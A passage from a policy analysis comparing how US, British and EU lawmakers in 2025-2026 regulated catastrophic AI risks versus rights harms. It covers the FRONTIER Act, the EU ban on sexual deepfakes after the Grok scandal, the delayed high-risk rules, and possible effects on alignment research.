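The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated catastrophic risks and harms to rights differently. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to tighten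 screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. It did not call for deleting the framework's material on harmful bias, but it gave that material no comparable support.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them but leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety. In the order, he criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results. A draft leaked in November also included criticism of California's SB 53 as a response to speculative dangers, but the final order left this out. The final order did not protect SB 53 either, so the omission is only modest evidence that the White House had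 become more tolerant of laws on catastrophic risk.

By June 2026, under another executive order, the administration was inviting frontier developers to share models with the government before release so that officials could assess their national security and cybersecurity risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes this arrangement as voluntary. The government had brought back some oversight of catastrophic risk, though weaker than Biden's reporting duty, but nothing equivalent for discrimination.

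A centre-left government in Britain made a similar choice in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. When the institute was founded in November 2023, evaluating AI's effects on society was one of its four priorities.

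The British case suggests that the separation between security and rights harms does not depend on American arguments about race. It also shows that how a harm is classified depends heavily on whether officials can describe it as a security problem. Child sexual abuse material injures individual children, as a rights harm does, but the British government treated it as a security matter because it is a serious crime. The change affected the institute's research but not the law, and British employers must still obey the Equality Act when they use AI.

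### The 2026 bills before Congress

Four proposals on frontier AI emerged in Congress in 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft released on 4 June, was the first. Like the state laws, it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. It would also require licensed outside organisations to judge whether each developer's safeguards were adequate.

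The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Damage that built up over many incidents could therefore count. But the draft kept the state laws' short list of incidents, so biased hiring still would not qualify.

The draft's other provisions dealt with some non-catastrophic harms. Employers would have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, and people who used AI to commit fraud would face higher penalties. The draft also ordered a study of whether officials pressure AI companies to suppress or promote lawful speech. Such pressure would harm the right to free expression, but the government would be causing that harm, and the study would not bind developers.

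In exchange for these federal rules, states would lose the power to make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws would still apply. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

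Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors split off the parts on frontier models and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees. Four of its six sponsors sat on one of them, Energy and Commerce (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

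The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes heavier duties than those in the state laws:

- Large developers would have to meet federal minimum requirements for their safety frameworks and have an annual compliance audit.
- The very largest would also have to keep a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. This tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.
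- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have to weigh discrimination or lost privacy against those benefits. A model with large economic benefits and a very small chance of helping terrorists could therefore pass, no matter how unfairly it scored job applicants.

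The FRONTIER Act would override much less state law than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the summary lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. The Act would expressly preserve general laws, rules for organisations that use AI, and protections for minors.

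The effect of the two texts on different kinds of state rule would be roughly as follows. The bias-testing duty is hypothetical.

| State or local rule | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Overridden for three years | Overridden, according to the sponsors' summary |
| California's duty to publish summaries of training data | Overridden for three years | Probably kept |
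| A duty on developers to test models for bias before release | Probably overridden for three years | Probably kept |
| A duty on employers to audit hiring software for bias | Kept | Kept |
| General civil rights law | Kept | Kept |

The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the June draft's distinction between developing and using AI would be hard to apply because many state laws cover both. For example, a state might require a risk assessment before the release of a system that employers will later use. Courts would have to decide whether that law regulated development or use.

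Senate negotiators worked on a separate bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published text specifying which ones. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

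A duty of care is the kind of open standard that companies had fought in California. In early September, the senators were already divided over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, even though the senators agreed that catastrophic risk matters, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that they might not even introduce a bill before the election.

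Senator Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat on technology policy, proposed a framework for frontier AI in the autumn. In response, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the differing state rules. For this part of the coalition, the main attraction of a federal safety law is that it would end state regulation.

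Some members of Congress proposed duties covering a wider range of harms. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Blackburn is a conservative Republican, so support for broader duties doesn't come only from Democrats. Protecting users is different from protecting the people a system judges, though, because a rejected job applicant may never have used the employer's software.

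Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act. Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats wrote the bill, which would forbid discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and require independent assessments before and after companies start using them. Congress has not passed it, but in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them. Republicans evidently do not oppose every protection of rights, but rules against discrimination are politically harder to pass than rules against sexual abuse.

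### Have legislators traded rights for catastrophe rules?

Critics of federal preemption suspect a bargain in which companies accept duties on catastrophic risk in exchange for relief from state rules that protect rights. The June draft gives this suspicion some support. Its only new safety duties for model developers concerned catastrophic risk, but it would have overridden all state regulation of model development. A state that wanted to make developers test for bias before release would probably have had to wait three years, with no federal duty to test for it in the meantime.

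The FRONTIER Act largely drops that bargain. States would mostly give up their own rules on catastrophic risk in return for stricter federal ones, and would keep their powers over discrimination and privacy. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also leave state civil rights laws in place. Neither bill would add protections for rights, but neither would trade away these state protections.

Advocates of catastrophic-risk rules didn't act as if they wanted to give up rights protections in exchange for those rules either. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed its override of state laws, partly because, according to Roll Call, he thought those laws did more for Americans on "child safety and consumer protections". Carson called preempting state laws a "generational mistake",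 and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best federal framework so far for governing frontier AI. But it said Congress should not pass it as written, and asked for a narrower override and stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override then gained the support of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group. One sponsor called that support critical "as we work to broaden the coalition", according to a press release collected by Capitol Releases.

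That endorsement suggests that rights groups will support a law on catastrophic risk if it leaves other protections alone. The alliance has limits. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections.

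An earlier vote also suggests that the two camps are not enemies. In 2025, Republicans tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing many rules on bias and frontier safety, without creating a federal duty on either. Groups that wanted different state laws therefore shared an interest in keeping states free to legislate. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, in an effort led by Blackburn and Cantwell, who rarely vote together.

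Narrower preemption could weaken that alliance. Civil rights groups, musicians and children's campaigners have less reason to fight a federal bill that threatens only frontier AI laws, and frontier safety groups might stay out if a bill threatened only discrimination laws. No bill has yet tested the second case.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

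AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party planned many new bills on AI systems and data centres. The outgoing Republican majority had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. Senate Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a debate over how to set up safeguards quickly, in which one senator proposed a special committee.

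The new majority may give rights more attention, at least in its investigations. Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned inquiries covers platforms, privacy, elections and surveillance by immigration authorities, as well as AI companies and chips. But its legislative agenda still seems to put severe dangers first. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported the party's argument that AI's rapid growth demands action. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

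Even if Democrats win Congress, they will still need allies. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes under its current rules, and President Trump can veto them. A bill on catastrophic risk can win Republican support on national security grounds, as the FRONTIER Act did in the House. A bill requiring companies to look for unintentional discrimination would need Trump's signature, and he has told agencies to stop prioritising such cases.

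### What people fear from AI

Americans strongly support regulating AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% said the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

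These answers don't show which guardrails people want, because a respondent who fears a cyberattack and one who fears an unfair loan decision can both say yes. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans favoured keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development, but the question combined a term often used for catastrophic risk with a common privacy concern.

In August 2024, a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults found that 71% were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to the misuse of people's personal information, and 55% about bias in decisions made by AI. A separate Pew survey of AI experts found the same level of concern about bias. Lawmakers therefore could not plausibly claim that the public is indifferent to these harms to rights.

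### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some researchers who study present-day harms argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. If they are right, the campaign for catastrophic-risk rules could have weakened support for rules protecting rights, even unintentionally. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

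Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how concerned participants were about different dangers. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups were probably due to the headlines.

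The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whatever they had read. The lack of a decline is more convincing because concern about immediate harms started high and had plenty of room to fall.

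The experiments are strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which worrying about one danger reduces a person's worry about another. They are less informative about public debate over several years, because participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. People who hear about extinction every week might eventually stop following news about biased software.

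Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether the warnings distract politicians. A voter can worry about two harms at once, but a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a negotiator can insist on only so many clauses. Warnings about extinction could therefore keep rules on bias out of a bill even if people remain just as worried about bias. The drafting of the EU Code would be a better place to look for this effect than a survey, but the responses to the drafts are confidential.

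### Why concern need not become law

Public concern affects legislation mainly when politicians expect to lose votes over it. Most people can tell a pollster they worry about AI bias without choosing a candidate because of it. People unfairly rejected by software also have no easy way to find one another and organise.

People who are very concerned about biased decisions may still want opposite rules, because they disagree about what equal treatment means. A legislator who proposes either rule will lose the support of some of the 55%. Disagreements about how to prevent biological attacks are less likely to follow party lines.

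Concern is also more effective at stopping a bill than at passing one. The senators who rejected the moratorium only had to agree that states should keep their powers. To pass a federal law, they would have to agree on which harms to cover, who should test the models, what penalties to set and which state laws to replace. The talks of September 2026 broke down even though they covered only catastrophic risk.

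Voters also had little part in many of the decisive choices. The chairs of the EU Code moved discrimination from one appendix to another, and the British government changed a research institute's priorities by announcement. A poll can show that these decisions did not match what people feared most, but few people would have known enough about them to object.

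## Rights harms that did become binding

Some rules on rights harms are very strict. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes carries higher maximum fines than the AI Act's duties on catastrophic risk. But the law that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's main protections against discrimination in hiring and credit. This law is a useful test of the explanations because the same negotiators treated two rights harms in opposite ways.

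### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has freely and explicitly consented. The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

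For providers, the ban covers apps intended for either purpose and general image generators without adequate safeguards against making such material. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the material. A designer who makes advertisements with a poorly protected generator therefore does not break the ban, although the generator's provider does.

The AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal reasons as deployers. A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is subject to criminal law instead, so the ban mainly affects providers.

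The regulation's recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers must also respond when users get around them. Cleaning the data and training the model to refuse change the underlying model, so EU lawmakers were willing to address a rights harm during development.

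The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, pictures of clothed people or ordinary medical images, and it allows someone to improve the contrast of an existing explicit photograph.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on systemic risk, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million for breaking the ban, but up to €60 million for failing to assess whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Small companies pay at most the lower of the two figures, so an app maker with sales of €1 million would face no more than €70,000. An order to withdraw the app may be a greater threat to such a company than the fine.

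Enforcement is uneven. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as systems inside very large platforms. These should include Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. National authorities supervise most other systems. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium's parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law.

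### From the Grok scandal to a ban

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature, and within days people were using it to undress women and girls in photographs. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that about 3 million of the 4.6 million Grok made in 11 days were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

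The Journal pointed out that the Center's report did not include the number of images Grok had made without the consent of the people in them, so the figures don't measure exactly what the EU later banned. Still, anyone on X could see the pictures, and nobody needed a technical study to understand the harm.

On 15 January 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* reported that 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre right to the far left, had asked the Commission for a ban. The Parliament was already working on amendments to simplify the AI Act, but the lead negotiators left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

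The Commission initially doubted that the AI Act needed an explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen believed that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance. The Commission was then using that act to investigate X, in a case opened on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). But the act's duties to assess and reduce such risks would not apply to a small stand-alone app.

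In March, the Commission told members of the Parliament that the AI Act did not ban systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). Spain had proposed a ban in January (Government of Spain, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes*, 2026), and France supported it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package unless it included the ban.

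Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its adoption on 16 June. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect less than a year after the scandal began.

The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban because it covered the whole package. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 99% of voting members of the centre-right group and 88% of the Socialists voted for it, while 76% of the Left group voted against. Most French members abstained, although France had championed the ban. Other parts of the package, such as looser rules for AI in machinery, probably influenced many of these votes. The letter from the 57 members and the four governments' threat are better evidence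 of a broad coalition.

### The same law postponed the rules on hiring and credit

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are its most detailed protection against discrimination. A company that sells hiring software must manage its risks, check its data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it delayed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

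The delay also affects the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before they use a high-risk system. They have to identify who could be affected, how those people might be harmed and what the organisation would do about it. Uuk notes that deployers must also update the assessment when circumstances change and notify the authorities of the results. Because the duty mainly covers public services, credit and insurance, most private employers won't have to do one for their hiring software even after 2027.

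The regulation also includes a generous exemption for older systems. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers after the deadline without meeting the new duties. It must comply only once it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so many may lose the exemption soon, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid large improvements. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

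EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would follow to comply were late, and several countries had not set up the necessary authorities. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had also called for a two-year pause. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the Parliament's press release.

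The official reasons are partly convincing. Thousands of companies sell or use high-risk systems, and a small vendor can't easily prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. But missing authorities did not delay the deepfake ban, which took effect while at least three countries were still unprepared. The EU also enforced the duties on general-purpose models without waiting for formal standards, because the Code was available instead. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the Act's earlier bans would also start on schedule.

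Despite the delay, the regulation kept the impact assessment, although deployers can now refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The regulation also clarified how equality bodies can obtain documents about AI systems from the authorities that supervise them. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, said it had turned an attempt to weaken AI rules into a win for women and children. That description is fair for deepfakes, but people facing discrimination in hiring or credit have to wait longer for protection.

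### Other binding rules on rights

Binding rules cover several other harms to rights. Most apply to a particular use of AI or to the organisation responsible for it.

The AI Act's first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They forbid, for example, AI that infers employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use people's faces or bodies to deduce their race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban on indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet followed press reports in 2020 that Clearview AI, an American company, had built a face recognition database this way. Some of the bans use broad terms, such as "social scoring", that no single test can measure.

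The US **Take It Down Act**, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed the law 409 to 2, and Meta, Google and Microsoft supported it. Some civil liberties groups opposed it because the short deadline could lead platforms to delete lawful material. The law does not require developers of image generators to build in safeguards.

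New York and California have binding rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, after parents had blamed chatbots for their teenage children's suicides. California requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI. Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots that technology companies had fought. The two state laws protect individuals from harms far below the catastrophic thresholds, though a teenager's safety is only partly a matter of rights.

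**Illinois's HB 3773** has applied to employers since 1 January 2026. It forbids them to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion, or to use postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics. They must also tell people when they use AI in such decisions. The law requires no audit, and employers could already be liable for discrimination, so it probably cost them much less than Colorado's duty of care would have.

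European regulators have used data protection law, which is older and not specific to AI, against AI developers. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month, until it had added an age check and made it easier for people to object to the use of their data. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected since May. Binding rules that protect rights can therefore apply to the training of a general-purpose model, although enforcement usually starts after a company has acted.

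### Do rights harms belong with the organisation using the AI?

Defenders of the uneven rules can describe them as a sensible division of labour. On this view, the duty to prevent discrimination belongs with the organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people, because it can check its own results and a court can hold it responsible.

On this view, a second duty on the developer would raise costs without improving protection, because the employer would still have to test its own hiring process. A reassuring test result from the developer might even make the employer less careful. The chairs of the EU Code used a version of this argument when they said other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had left out.

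The defence depends on those other laws working, and the postponement weakens it considerably. For 16 months after August 2026, the AI Office can enforce a developer's duties on biological weapons, but no authority can enforce the high-risk duties on the makers of hiring software. The delay is temporary, and equality and data protection law still apply, but the European Commission's overview of the AI Act calls existing protection "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring".

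Duties on deployers also deal poorly with harms that originate in the model, such as learned prejudice that passes into every hiring tool built on it. A model can repeat personal information from its training data, and a deployer who only rents access to the model can't delete that information.

The AI Act offers a partial solution. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply. A hiring software company could therefore ask the model's developer for the results of bias tests. But the EU postponed this duty along with the rest, and the developer will have no results to share if it never ran the tests.

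A recital in the European Union's amending regulation says that harmful bias can arise in AI models, not only in high-risk systems, which is good evidence that lawmakers knew about the problem. The regulation therefore removes a legal obstacle to bias testing by allowing developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as people's ethnicity to find and correct bias. But lawmakers chose not to require the testing, and the regulation states that this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

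The deepfake ban is even harder to reconcile with a strict division of labour. The person who asks for the image commits the most direct wrong, and in 2024 the EU had already required member states to criminalise creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. Virkkunen also relied on existing law when she initially pointed to the Digital Services Act. Lawmakers still put a duty on providers, because one good safeguard can stop many users from making such images.

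The same reasoning supports a duty to test models for learned bias, though less strongly, because an employer is easier to find than an anonymous user and has lawful reasons to screen applicants. The division of labour makes sense for bias that depends on an employer's criteria, but it doesn't justify letting developers skip testing for bias that the model itself has learned.

### What the binding cases have in common

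The table compares eight cases on the main explanations and on whether a scandal prompted the rule. The scores are rough judgements. "Measurability" means how easily an authority could check for the harm or for compliance, and "coalition" means the range of people who supported the duty. The table omits data protection law because lawmakers wrote it before today's general-purpose models existed.

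| Case | Outcome | Measurability | Industry resistance | Breadth of coalition | Triggering scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Binding since December 2026 | Fairly high | Low | Broad | Yes |
| AI Act's earlier bans | Binding since February 2025 | Low to moderate | Moderate | Fairly broad | For some |
| US Take It Down Act | Binding since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 | High | Low | Very broad | Yes |
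| California's companion chatbot law | Binding since January 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Broad | Yes |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Binding since January 2026 | Fairly high | Low | Moderate | No |
| EU high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Moderate | High | Broad in 2024, weaker by 2026 | Partly |
| Discrimination in the EU Code | Left to signatories' judgement | Moderate | Unclear | Moderate | No |
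| Colorado's 2024 discrimination law | Replaced before it took effect | Fairly high | High | Narrow | No |

Industry resistance best separates the binding rules from the other cases. It was low or moderate for all five binding rules and high for two of the other three cases. Resistance is unclear for the third, discrimination in the Code, because the responses to the drafts are confidential. If those responses showed that companies did not object to keeping coverage of discrimination compulsory, the pattern would be much weaker.

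Measurability explains these cases less well. Illinois and Colorado both tried to prevent discriminatory outcomes, which an authority could measure in either state by comparing selection rates, but only the Illinois law took effect. The deepfake ban also required a good deal of judgement. A tester can ask an image generator for forbidden pictures 1,000 times and count how often it produces one, but the regulation doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Nor can anyone tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented. Although the harm depended on context, lawmakers could still write a binding rule, because they expected systems intended for intimate images to collect proof of consent.

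The breadth of the coalition is a closer rival explanation. Four of the five binding rules had at least fairly broad support. But eight of the AI Act's negotiators, from several political groups, objected to the Code's treatment of discrimination and failed to get discrimination back on the compulsory list. A broad political alliance was probably less useful for the Code than it would be in a parliament, because the drafters needed companies to sign rather than a majority vote.

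Scandals seem to affect how soon binding rules arrive more than whether they do. The Grok images led to a ban within a year, whereas Illinois legislated on discrimination without any comparable event. The Netherlands did have a discrimination scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Five years later, the Act's high-risk rules were delayed anyway. The Dutch parents took years to establish what had happened, while millions of people could see Grok's pictures immediately.

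Companies' resistance to a rule may depend partly on what it would cost them and how embarrassing it would be to oppose. Few large companies earn much from software that undresses people in photographs, so the deepfake ban threatened little they wanted to defend. Hiring software is a lawful product, and a strict duty would affect all of its many customers. A scandal can also reduce resistance, because no company wants to be seen defending sexual images of children.

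These eight cases are a small, hand-picked sample, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to rate resistance as low where a rule passed. The five binding rules also apply to different groups, such as employers in Illinois, and platforms and people who publish images under the Take It Down Act. None of the five requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for discrimination.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, with heavy fines for violations, despite intense lobbying against it by technology companies. Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance had strengthened the regulation's supporters during the negotiations. A broad coalition can therefore overcome industry resistance, at least when a scandal has made the harm hard to ignore.

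## Effects on alignment research

Rules that require attention to certain dangers influence which tests people build. The evidence supports only this part of critics' argument that the uneven rules distort research by leading scientists to study the dangers that laws and company policies name and neglect the rest. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend and within human values, was growing rapidly before any of these laws applied, and very little of what its researchers publish at conferences is about the dangers the laws name.

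### The chain that critics propose

Silva and co-author Serena Oduro, in the study of company frameworks and research papers discussed earlier, argue that the frameworks "decide which evaluations get built". The evaluations then influence which research scientists can fund and publish. The argument has three steps:

1. A company that must assess a danger needs tests for it, so it builds them or pays someone else to.
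2. The tests attract money and publications, because they give researchers a score to improve and give funders and reviewers a result to judge.
3. Researchers, who need grants and publications, move towards the subjects that have tests.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar effect of definitions. A field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. If research on biased hiring software doesn't count as AI safety, someone who does it may be ineligible for a safety grant and may not be invited to a hearing on a safety bill.

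The influence could also run from research to law. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) argues that safety and ethics researchers each give policymakers an incomplete idea of alignment. If so, the law separates catastrophic risks from harms to rights partly because researchers had already done so.

### Do required categories decide which tests exist?

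The first step has the best support. Emmerson and colleagues organised their public index of tests around the Code's four compulsory risks. Google added its manipulation threshold two months after the Code made manipulation one of them, and later published a method for testing it, although the company may have planned this anyway.

Customers, like regulators, can lead developers to test for particular harms. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech and violent material. One interviewee said it "gets very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another said that companies buying AI worry that toxic output could embarrass them, while bias is less closely tied to their reputation. None of the frontier laws specifically requires tests for toxic language, so developers can test heavily for a harm that isn't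 on a list of catastrophic risks.

There is little sign that companies' safety frameworks displaced reporting on bias. On Reuel and colleagues' scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.43 for bias in the last quarter of 2022, before any company had such a framework. Two years later, when the leading companies had one, the average was 0.42. The scores varied a lot between quarters, partly because each quarter included different models, but reporting on bias was already poor before the frameworks appeared.

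Public reporting on dangerous capabilities is poor too. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on the state of AI, checked whether the developers of seven leading models had published results on nine well-known safety and responsibility benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results for more than two. The nine included both BBQ, which tests for stereotypes, and WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons. Companies run many tests privately, so these gaps don't show how much testing they do.

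In a survey of business leaders in the same chapter, sixty per cent said the EU's General Data Protection Regulation influenced their decisions on responsible AI, more than named any other rule or standard. This supports the idea that binding rules to protect rights can change how companies behave, which is consistent with the critics' argument.

The share of surveyed businesses actively reducing risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, while the share doing so for national security rose only from 4% to 6%. Cybersecurity and inaccurate answers received much more attention than either. This doesn't suggest that businesses are neglecting fairness in order to work on catastrophic risks. The survey covered many industries, so its respondents' priorities may differ from those of AI developers.

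### From risk lists to money and people

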